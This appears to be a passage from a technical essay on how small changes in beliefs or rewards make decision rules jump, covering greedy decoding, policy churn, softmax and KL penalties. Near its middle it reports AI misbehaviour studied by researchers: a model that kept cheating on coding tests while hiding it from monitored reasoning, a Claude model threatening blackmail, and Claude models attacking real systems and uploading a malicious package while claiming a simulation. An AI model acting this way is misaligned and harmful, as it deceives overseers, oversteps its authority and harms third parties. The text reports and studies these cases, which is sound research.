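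Suppose opening the floodgate also ruins fields worth 1,000, which the operator's utility leaves out. At *p* = 0.09 the operator keeps the gate closed, and the true value is −9. At *p* = 0.11 the operator opens it, and the true value is −10 − 1,000 = −1,010. Raising the belief by 0.02 makes the true result about 1,000 worse, but only 1 worse by the operator's own utility.

The 2ε bound still holds. If we treat the missing fields as an error of 1,000 in the utility function, the bound allows a loss of up to 2,000. But the bound only helps someone who knows the size of the error, and anyone who knew that would correct it.

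The fields are ruined because the operator leaves them out of the calculation. The jump only determines the *p* at which the harm begins. The operator opens the gate at every *p* above 0.10, not just near the tie. At *p* = 0.5, opening is really 960 worse than leaving the gate closed, and even when a flood is certain it is 910 worse. An operator who counted the fields would never open the gate.

Smoothing the policy wouldn't save the fields either. The operator whose policy ramps between 0.05 and 0.15 spares them 40% of the time at *p* = 0.11, but ruins them 40% of the time at *p* = 0.09, where the maximizer would have spared them. If forecasts are spread evenly over the ramp, the two operators ruin the fields equally often.

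I think this reply is mostly right, but the jump does make the harm harder to see coming. 

Anyone who has watched the maximizer only on days with *p* below 0.10 has seen no damage and has no reason to expect any. The harm is also greatest where it starts, just above the tie, because the true loss from opening the gate instead of keeping it closed is 1,010 − 100*p*, or almost exactly 1,000 at that point. The operator with the ramp would already have opened the gate on about one day in ten at *p* = 0.06, which might have alerted someone, though each such opening means losing a set of fields.

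### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value causes another problem, which is easy to confuse with a jump. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent that always chooses this way should expect its choice to turn out worse than estimated, even if its estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if the agent has overestimated it.

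Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.10, and the operator's estimate is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.12. At 0.08, the operator leaves the gate closed and expects a value of −8. At 0.12, the operator opens it and expects −10. The true value is −10 either way, so the operator overestimates the value by 1 on average. This happens even though the estimates of *p* are unbiased and neither choice is a mistake.

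Smith and Winkler's main example has three options, each with a true value of 0, and independent, normally distributed errors in the estimates. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. With ten options, the average gap is 1.54. This gap, the disappointment, shrinks if the options' true values differ. The table shows the disappointment when the three true values are spaced Δ standard deviations apart. Its figures come from a 2007 correction, in which Smith and Winkler report that their original simulation made the disappointment shrink too fast.

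| Gap Δ between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment is greatest at Δ = 0, but the agent loses nothing by its choice there because all three options are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of experiments, also distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from regret over choosing it, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

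The curse can occur even when the best choice changes smoothly. For the gate that can open by any fraction *a* at a cost of 10*a*², the best fraction is 5*p*. With the same two estimates of *p*, the operator opens it 40% or 60% of the way and expects −7.4 on average, but the true value is −7.6 in both cases. The operator is disappointed by 0.2 on average, but only 0.1 of this is a real loss, because the best possible value is −7.5.

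Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. Suppose options of this kind are worth 0 on average, and their true values vary as much as the errors do. The agent should then halve every estimate. If the prior is right, this removes the average disappointment, but it doesn't change the ranking or the agent's choices. The ranking can change if some estimates are noisier than others. For example, if a noisy estimate of 3 should be quartered and a more reliable estimate of 2 should be halved, they become 0.75 and 1, and the second option now ranks higher. Either way, the agent still takes the option with the highest corrected estimate, and its choice still jumps when two of these tie.

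Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the agent is supposed to get these probability distributions. One answer is a hierarchical model, which uses the spread of the estimates to infer how much the true values vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another from a year later both use this approach.

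### The margin

An agent can check how close it is to a jump by calculating its margin, the smallest change in belief that would make a different option best. At *p* = 0.09 the operator's margin is 0.01, and at *p* = 0.20 it is 0.10. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs proposed this measure in their 1968 reexamination of *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, as one of six ways to help people who aren't satisfied with their own probabilities. They also gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest change.

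When total variation measures the change, the calculation is simple:

1. Pick a rival to the current best option, and work out the rival's advantage in each state (its utility there minus the current option's).
2. Average these advantages using the current probabilities. The result is negative, and its size is the current option's lead.
3. Move probability from the state where the rival's advantage is lowest to the state where it is highest, until the lead is gone. If the first state runs out of probability, continue with the next lowest.
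4. Repeat this for every rival. The smallest amount moved is the margin.

Suppose the operator assigns 0.90 to dry weather, 0.06 to a minor flood that would cost 50, and 0.04 to a severe one that would cost 150. Leaving the gate closed is worth −3 − 6 = −9, which is 1 better than opening it. Opening is 10 worse in dry weather, 40 better in a minor flood and 140 better in a severe one. Each unit of probability moved from dry weather to a severe flood therefore reduces the lead by 150, so the margin is 1/150, or about 0.007. If the probability moved to a minor flood instead, it would take a shift of 1/50, or 0.02, to erase the lead.

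The margin shrinks as the stakes grow. If a severe flood caused a loss of 15,000 and had a probability of 0.0004, leaving the gate closed would still be better by 1, but the margin would be only about 0.00007. If utility is unbounded, there may be no margin. The margin also depends on how one measures distance between beliefs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2016) reviews methods that test whether the best action stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the model, including neighbourhoods defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on the ratios of probabilities.

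A small margin may be harmless, since a wrong choice near a tie loses little by the agent's own utility. In *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* (1969), Pierce and Folks therefore modified the measure to use the nearest belief at which switching would raise expected utility by a fixed amount ε. At any nearer belief, the original choice is within ε of the best. For an operator at *p* = 0.09 who accepts a loss of up to 5, that belief is 0.15, where leaving the gate closed is worth −15 and opening it −10. The operator's belief can therefore be off by 0.06 before the loss exceeds 5, though the margin is only 0.01.

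Like the 2ε bound, Pierce and Folks's measure counts the saving in the agent's own utility, so it misses anything that utility leaves out. The ordinary margin can be more useful when that utility may be incomplete. Ringuest (1997) applies the idea to the weights that a decision-maker gives to several goals, as well as to probabilities. Suppose the operator gives the fields a fraction *w* of their true worth, so that opening the gate means a loss of 10 + 1,000*w*. At *p* = 0.11, the expected loss from leaving it closed is 11, so the operator keeps it closed for any *w* above 0.001. At *p* = 0.5, *w* would have to exceed 0.04. Near the tie, even an operator who only faintly suspected that the fields mattered would have kept the gate closed, which is one reason an agent might ask for help when its margin is small.

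## Abrupt switches of behaviour in trained AI systems

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary before each choice. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero), the software always takes the token with the highest score. This is an argmax rule, and anyone running the model can see its margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. But the scores reflect how likely each token is to come next, not how good the finished answer will be.

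### Rounding errors at near-ties

Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server usually processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server may give the same result every time for a given batch, but that users don't control which other requests share a batch with theirs.

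*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs in which a model's answers were identical up to a certain point. For the next word, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in the other. The chosen word changed even though the two distributions are only about 0.03 apart in total variation. The model was using BF16, a number format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The lead of "know" in the first run corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, so a single rounding step could have erased it.

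Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, one for each combination of chip type (two types), number of chips (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The questions and the models stayed the same, so the change in input was tiny. The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups on AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems. The figures for length are averages over the problems. FP16 rounds more finely than BF16, and FP32 much more finely than either.

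| Model | Accuracy in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Length in tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a flipped token can affect more text. Their top two candidates for the next token are also often almost equally likely.

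The accuracy figures exaggerate the effect because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model in the table had a standard deviation in accuracy of only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. In FP32, 2.2% diverged.

Individual flips are rare. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026), a small model made 32,640 next-token choices, first with each text processed alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), while repeating the unbatched run changed none. All 62 were among the 1,405 choices where the best token led by less than 0.05. If flips at this rate were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one, and the model would base everything after the flip on a different text.

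The reasoning behind the 2ε bound predicts this pattern. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) applies that reasoning to agents that choose by estimated value. An error can change their choice only where the best option leads by at most twice the error.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same chip. Between 49% and 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and the task. One small model gave different answers to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems, and 30 of those answers diverged where the top two tokens were exactly tied. The accumulated rounding error inside the model was about as large for the answers that agreed, but in those answers the top token typically had a big lead.

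### What a flipped token costs

A different answer is often just as good. When Du and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-3B write programs, the two formats produced the same text for only 26.2% of the problems, but both programs passed or both failed on 97.6%.

The same model did worse on the school mathematics problems. Of 100 problems, it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the format determined whether the answer was right on 19 of them. Its total score was nearly the same in both formats, at 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. For another model, which solved about two thirds of the problems, the format changed whether the answer was right on only 2% of them.

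On average, then, these flips lose almost nothing, like the floodgate operator's mistakes near 0.10. But a flip can determine whether the system answers a particular question correctly. The 2ε bound doesn't rule this out, because two tokens with nearly equal likelihood can lead to answers of very different value.

Abrupt switches can mislead people who test models one answer at a time. In a case from *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model answered the same geometry problem twice with greedy decoding. The answers matched for 1,523 characters and then diverged in the middle of a sentence. A comparison of the two runs counted the problem as a lost ability, although nobody had trained the model between the runs.

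Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the problem but takes about twice the memory and time. Du and colleagues instead redid only the last step of the calculation in FP32, and only when the top two scores were within 0.001 of each other. For the small model, this raised agreement between the formats from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. The method did not work when the difference had arisen earlier in the calculation, and it gave no benefit with batches of eight or more.

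Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to widen the margins by training models to prefer their top token more strongly. Flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the models lost between 1.3 and 2.9 points of accuracy. The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before, typically 0.125, so the training had made near-ties rarer but models were no less likely to flip when they reached one.

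The size of the change in input is harder to determine when a model works as an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 programming tasks. In ten attempts at the whole set at temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. Rounding probably explains some of this, but the agents also ran software tools, whose timing and output can vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also found that gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, but a hosted service may introduce variation that users can't see.

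### Policy churn

Researchers had already seen frequent switches in agents that were still learning. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. A neural network estimates the value of each action, and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Periodic updates adjust the network, each fitting it to a small batch of past experience.

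For the agent DoubleDQN, a single update based on 32 moves changed the highest-valued action in about 9% of situations. For R2D2, an agent with a quite different design, the figure was about 6%. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of situations, and the median answer was 1,000. Many of the changes were not improvements. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of choices after the agent's play had stopped improving.

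One update uses very little data, but it can shift the value estimates for many unrelated situations at once, so it isn't a small change the way a rounding error is. Near-ties between actions seem to be part of the explanation, since a training method that widened the gap between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially. The network matters too, because churn dropped dramatically when only a simple linear part of it could change.

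Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn can be useful because it makes an agent try different actions. Such agents normally explore by occasionally taking a random action. DoubleDQN still learned well in many games without these random actions, but it often failed completely when it also chose its moves with an older, rarely updated copy of the network.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, emphasize the harm from churn instead. An unintended change in the value estimates alters the policy, which then distorts later updates to the estimates, and so on. They penalized changes in the network's output for situations outside the current batch, and agents learned better in a range of games and simulated robot tasks. The two findings are compatible because an agent needs much less churn than it usually has. Schaul and colleagues found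 that an agent kept most of the benefit for exploration if it refreshed the network it acted with about once every 1,000 updates.

### Slightly different rewards

Xu proved that small changes in reward can make the best policy jump at a tie, and also looked for such jumps in practice. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. Xu then repeated the training twice, once with a slightly modified safety reward model, and once with the original reward models but without about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both retrained models performed markedly differently from the original on tests of safety and human values.

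These experiments are suggestive, but they don't establish that a small change caused a jump. Xu doesn't give the size of the change to the reward model. Xu also reports no repeat runs with identical settings, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The 200 prompts may be a small share of the data, but they were borderline cases, where the rewards for being helpful and for avoiding harm may conflict, so they could easily have had more influence than 200 typical prompts. Comparing two trained models also can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change.

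Xu also interprets several other groups' results as policy jumps, but the changes in those studies were large or of unknown size. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model that had been cheating on coding tests, and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed the cheating. The model still cheated in some cases, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Xu considers this an abrupt shift but grants that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) taught a model to reason at a requested length by subtracting 0.0003 from its reward for every token above or below the target. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens would therefore reduce the reward by 0.3, which is large given that a correct answer earns 1.

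### Whether the situation is real

Safety researchers often test models in invented situations, so it matters whether a model would act differently if it took the situation to be real. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair, which it had learned about from emails. According to a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed some willingness to behave this way, but Anthropic knew of no cases in actual use.

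To test whether the model's belief that the situation is real causes its behaviour, researchers can change the evidence and run the model again. This is a better test than sorting the existing runs by whether the model wrote that the situation was real and comparing how often it did harm, because something else might have caused both what the model wrote and what it did.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to the models'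 mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, on the grounds that what Claude wrote was not enough to establish what it believed.

An agent that considers an attack harmless in a simulation and harmful on the real internet faces a decision like the floodgate operator's, with *p* as the probability that the target is real. It should stop once *p* passes some threshold. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the upload. With the original evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns. With stronger signs of a real network, it did so in 88%. Yet it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with both sets of evidence.

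The model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of reruns.

This could mean that the model's threshold was close to certainty. But it could also mean that the beliefs it wrote down had little influence on its actions, and some of Anthropic's other results point that way:

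- When asked for the probability that its target was real, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. The stated belief seems to have followed the action here.
- Separate copies of the model, shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The original model had clearly done so for about 1%.
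- A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The model had the same instruction in both cases.

In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked several outside systems and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten turns in 5.5% of runs, and never when the company's name was fictional. It always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when Anthropic began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

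The model's written reasoning does seem to have affected its behaviour here, although a sentence placed in that reasoning may act as a cue to stop as well as a belief. Going from "simulated" to "real" also moves *p* from near 0 to near 1, and even the operator with the gentle ramp would change course completely over that range. Testing whether the model's behaviour jumps would require varying the strength of the evidence in small steps.

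A model may attack a target even when it believes the target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company, but attacked it because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

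## Random choice weighted by value: softmax and posterior sampling

Greedy decoding is the zero-temperature case of softmax. At higher temperatures, softmax draws the next token at random and gives higher-scoring tokens a higher probability. Any agent that can assign values to its options can use the same rule. The probabilities change gradually with the values, so they don't jump at a tie. Posterior sampling gets a similar result by drawing one possible world at random from the agent's belief and choosing the best option in that world.

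### The softmax rule

If option *a* has expected utility *v*(*a*) and the temperature is *T*, softmax picks it with probability

P(*a*) = exp(*v*(*a*)/*T*) / sum over all options *b* of exp(*v*(*b*)/*T*)

The odds of choosing *a* over *b* are exp((*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*))/*T*), as for the players in a quantal response equilibrium, so they depend on the two values only through their difference. If *a* is better than *b* by the temperature *T*, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If it is better by 10*T*, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

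At the floodgate, opening leads by 100*p* − 10. The last three columns give the probability of opening.

| Flood probability *p* | Lead of opening | *T* = 5 | *T* = 1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | anything |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.88 | over 0.999 | 1 |

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple goal. The entropy of a choice is −(sum over options of P(*a*) ln P(*a*)). It is 0 if one option is certain and ln *n* if *n* options are equally likely. Suppose an agent wants to maximize its expected value plus *T* times the entropy:

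1. Adding a little probability to option *a* raises the expected value at the rate *v*(*a*), and changes the entropy term at the rate −*T*(ln P(*a*) + 1).
2. At the best mixture, moving probability from one option to another can't help. So *v*(*a*) − *T* ln P(*a*) must be the same for every option.
3. Therefore ln P(*a*) equals *v*(*a*)/*T* plus a constant. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant and gives softmax.

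This is the entropy regularization that Xu uses to restore continuity. It works for the same reason as the curved penalty for opening the gate partway. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is always exactly one best mixture.

### How fast the probabilities can change

Suppose no option's value changes by more than ε. Xu proves that the changes in the options' probabilities, added up without regard to sign, come to at most ε/*T*. The total variation distance is half this sum, so the policy moves by at most ε/(2*T*). The proof follows the probabilities as the values change:

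1. Let each value change at some rate *r*(*a*) between −1 and 1. Differentiating the formula shows that P(*a*) changes at the rate P(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − the average rate)/*T*, where the average weights each option by its probability. An option gains probability only if its value rises faster than average.
2. The summed change is therefore 1/*T* times the average distance between the options' rates and their mean.
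3. That distance is greatest when some options rise at the full rate of 1 and the rest fall at −1. If the rising options have total probability *s*, it is 4*s*(1 − *s*), which is never more than 1.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a sharper bound when few values change. The absolute changes in probability sum to at most half the sum of the absolute changes in value, divided by the temperature. Moving *p* from 0.09 to 0.11 changes the value of leaving the gate closed by 2 and doesn't affect the value of opening it. At *T* = 5, the changes in probability therefore sum to at most 0.2, so the probability of opening can rise by at most 0.1. The actual rise is just under 0.1.

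The bound also applies to errors in the agent's beliefs if utility has a finite range *R*. A belief error of δ in total variation changes any action's value by at most *R*δ, so it changes the policy by at most *R*δ/(2*T*). If *R* is larger, the agent needs a higher temperature to keep the same bound.

For choices in sequence, Xu shows that a change of ε in the rewards moves the policy in each state by at most ε/(2*T*(1 − γ)). With *T* = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that bound is 0.5. The entropy bonus also makes the agent prefer states where it has several comparable actions, even if they bring no extra reward. With the same *T* and γ, having two equally good actions at every step is worth an extra ln 2/(1 − γ), or about 69. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted total is at most 100, so the agent might give up most of it to keep several comparable actions available.

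### What softmax costs

Softmax sometimes takes a worse option on purpose. With *n* options, the expected loss is at most *T* ln *n*:

1. Softmax maximizes expected value plus *T* times entropy, so on this measure it does at least as well as always taking the best option, which has no entropy.
2. The entropy of softmax is at most ln *n*.
3. So its expected value is at most *T* ln *n* below the best.

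For two options, the bound on the average loss is 0.69*T*, but the average loss never exceeds about 0.28*T*. At a temperature of 5, it is therefore at most about 1.4. Doubling the temperature halves the bound on sensitivity and doubles the bound on the loss.

Softmax picks bad options much more often when there are many of them. Suppose one option is worth ten temperatures more than each of a million others. Its weight is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, against a combined weight of 1,000,000 for the rest, so softmax picks it only about 2% of the time. It would need a lead of nearly 14 temperatures to be chosen half the time. Xu has a related worry about language models, that softmax may give subtly wrong or made-up statements a substantial probability if a reward model barely penalizes them.

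Softmax also depends on how the agent lists its options. Suppose either of two identical levers opens the floodgate, and the operator counts them as separate options. At *p* = 0.09 and *T* = 5, the probability of opening rises from 0.45 to 0.62, although leaving the gate closed is still better. With a hundred levers it would be 0.99. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after a model of travel that predicts fewer people will drive if half the buses are painted a new colour. The number of levers doesn't affect whether a maximizer opens the gate.

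### Ratios of probabilities

Total variation is a poor measure of changes in the probability of rare events. If an agent takes a catastrophic action once in a billion choices, a limit of 0.01 on the total variation between its old and new choice probabilities would still allow that action to become as frequent as once in a hundred.

Softmax also limits the ratio between an option's new and old probabilities. If no value changes by more than ε, each weight exp(*v*(*a*)/*T*) changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/*T*), and so does the sum of the weights. An option's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/*T*). With *T* = 5 and ε = 1, this factor is about 1.5, so the probability of the one-in-a-billion action could rise to at most about 1.5 in a billion.

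Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar used this property in 2007 to protect privacy. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any published result by only a small factor, so that the result reveals little about that person. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism scores each possible result against the data and draws one by softmax, with a temperature that depends on how much one person's data can change a score.

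The ratio bound keeps an action rare under small errors only if it was rare without them. Softmax gives every option some probability, so an agent that makes 22,000 choices will take an action with utility ten temperatures below the best option's about once. For a catastrophic action to have a one-in-a-billion chance per choice, its utility to the agent must be about 21 temperatures below the best option's. If the agent's utility leaves out whatever makes the action catastrophic, the action may not be rare.

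### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper on clinical trials. Liu and Li (2015) note in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that it amounts to choosing each action with the probability that the action is best.

Suppose the operator's possible worlds are "flood" and "no flood". The operator draws "flood" with probability *p* and opens the gate only when it does, so the gate opens with probability *p*. Raising *p* from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the probability of opening by 0.02.

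Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, under posterior sampling, the action probabilities never change by more than the belief does, in total variation. For any set of actions, the agent picks an action from the set with the same probability that its belief assigns to the worlds where the best action is in the set. Those worlds form an event, and total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, so the policy can't change more than the belief. Unlike the softmax bound, this one doesn't depend on the stakes. A softmax operator would need a temperature of 25 to be equally insensitive, and would then open the gate 40% of the time even if a flood were impossible.

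But posterior sampling also doesn't take the stakes into account. At *p* = 0.5, opening the gate is better by 40, yet the operator leaves it closed half the time and loses 20 on average. The operator can reduce this loss by drawing several worlds, averaging each option's value over them, and taking the best. With nine draws, a single flood is enough to justify opening. At *p* = 0.5, the probability of opening is then 0.998, and the average loss falls to about 0.08. As *p* goes from 0.09 to 0.11, the probability of opening rises from 0.57 to 0.65. Simchowitz and colleagues show that with *k* draws the policy moves at most *k* times as much as the belief, so the number of draws plays a role similar to temperature, and with very many draws the agent is nearly a maximizer.

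### Uncertainty about the world and noise in the choice

In most work on posterior sampling, a world specifies how well each action does on average, rather than a single outcome such as a flood. An operator might be unsure whether the river floods on 6% or 14% of such days. If the two rates are equally likely and opening the gate is best under only one of them, posterior sampling opens it half the time. The choice stops being random as records accumulate and the operator becomes sure of the rate, whereas under softmax it stays random until someone lowers the temperature.

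This makes posterior sampling useful for learning, because it tries whatever might turn out to be best, but it also protects the agent only against errors the agent recognizes as possible. Suppose one operator is certain that the river floods on 9.9% of such days and another is certain that it floods on 10.1%. Under posterior sampling, the first always leaves the gate closed and the second always opens it. The bound still holds, but only because their beliefs give probability to different worlds and so are at distance 1. Under softmax with a temperature of 5, the first would open the gate 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%.

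The prior also matters to an agent that learns by posterior sampling. Liu and Li studied the case of two actions and two possible worlds, and measured regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. If the agent initially gives the true world a small probability *w*, its regret over *N* choices can grow in proportion to √(*N*/*w*). An agent that starts with *w* = 0.00001 may therefore lose about ten times as much reward as one that starts with 0.001, although their priors differ by less than 0.001 in total variation. The agent rarely samples a world it considers unlikely, so it may take a long time to discover that this world is the true one.

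An agent that can learn only from records gains nothing from exploring. For this case, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a pessimistic variant that still draws at random, but only from the worlds where the policy does worst.

### Staying close to a base distribution

Softmax wouldn't favour the gate with many levers if the operator gave the levers a fixed total weight and divided it among them. More generally, an agent can start from a base distribution, a trusted distribution over actions, and pay a penalty for departing from it. Developers often train language models this way, with the original model as the base. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P(*a*)/P₀(*a*)) over the actions the new policy takes, where P₀ is the base. The agent maximizes

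expected reward − β × KL(P, P₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by the same steps as for softmax:

P(*a*) is proportional to P₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β)

If the base gives every option the same probability, this is softmax with temperature β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base as the prior and the reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer, though practical training methods only approximate it.

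Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, need a base distribution because there is no list of options to count, so Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, measure entropy relative to a fixed reference distribution. They also show that, under certain conditions, the entropy penalty makes training converge exponentially fast to the policy that is best with the penalty included, rather than the one with the highest reward.

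The bounds on sensitivity are the same as for softmax, since the base doesn't change when the rewards do. The loss is at most β ln(1/P₀(*a*)), where *a* is the best option, so a good base makes the loss much smaller. In the example with a million bad options, a base that gave the good one a probability of 1% would raise its chance of being chosen from 2% to 99.6%.

The penalty does not correct errors in the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the base, the odds between them depend only on the difference in measured reward. Overrating a bad image by 3β therefore multiplies its odds by about 20. A larger β would help, but the policy would learn less from the reward where it is right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes that the method needs either a good base or a good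 reward to get near the best result. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained without the penalty did badly with an ordinary reward model, but the penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was deliberately pessimistic about unfamiliar answers.

### Rewards with heavy tails

KL divergence is an average, so a very large proportional change in the probability of a very rare event may add little to it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail for this reason when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

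Suppose a policy raises the chance of a reward above some threshold *x* to 10/*x*, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table gives the divergence for a heavy tail, where the base policy's reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, and for a light tail, where that probability is *e*^(−*x*). The Rényi divergence in the fourth column gives more weight to large probability ratios.

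| Threshold *x* | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | Rényi (order 2), heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy gets a much higher measured reward but does no more good than the base policy, because it acts differently only once in 100,000 times. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

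To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and required a KL divergence of 13.35, because an ordinary language model would almost never write that text.

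Heavy optimization can lower the quality of answers even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. Nearly all the answers with extremely high rewards will then be mediocre. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall under heavy optimization even though reward models seem light-tailed.

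The paper also concedes that training may never find the policies in its proof, and that capping the reward prevents the problem. With a cap, the penalized policy can raise the probability of any action only by a limited factor. But a cap can cause other errors. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

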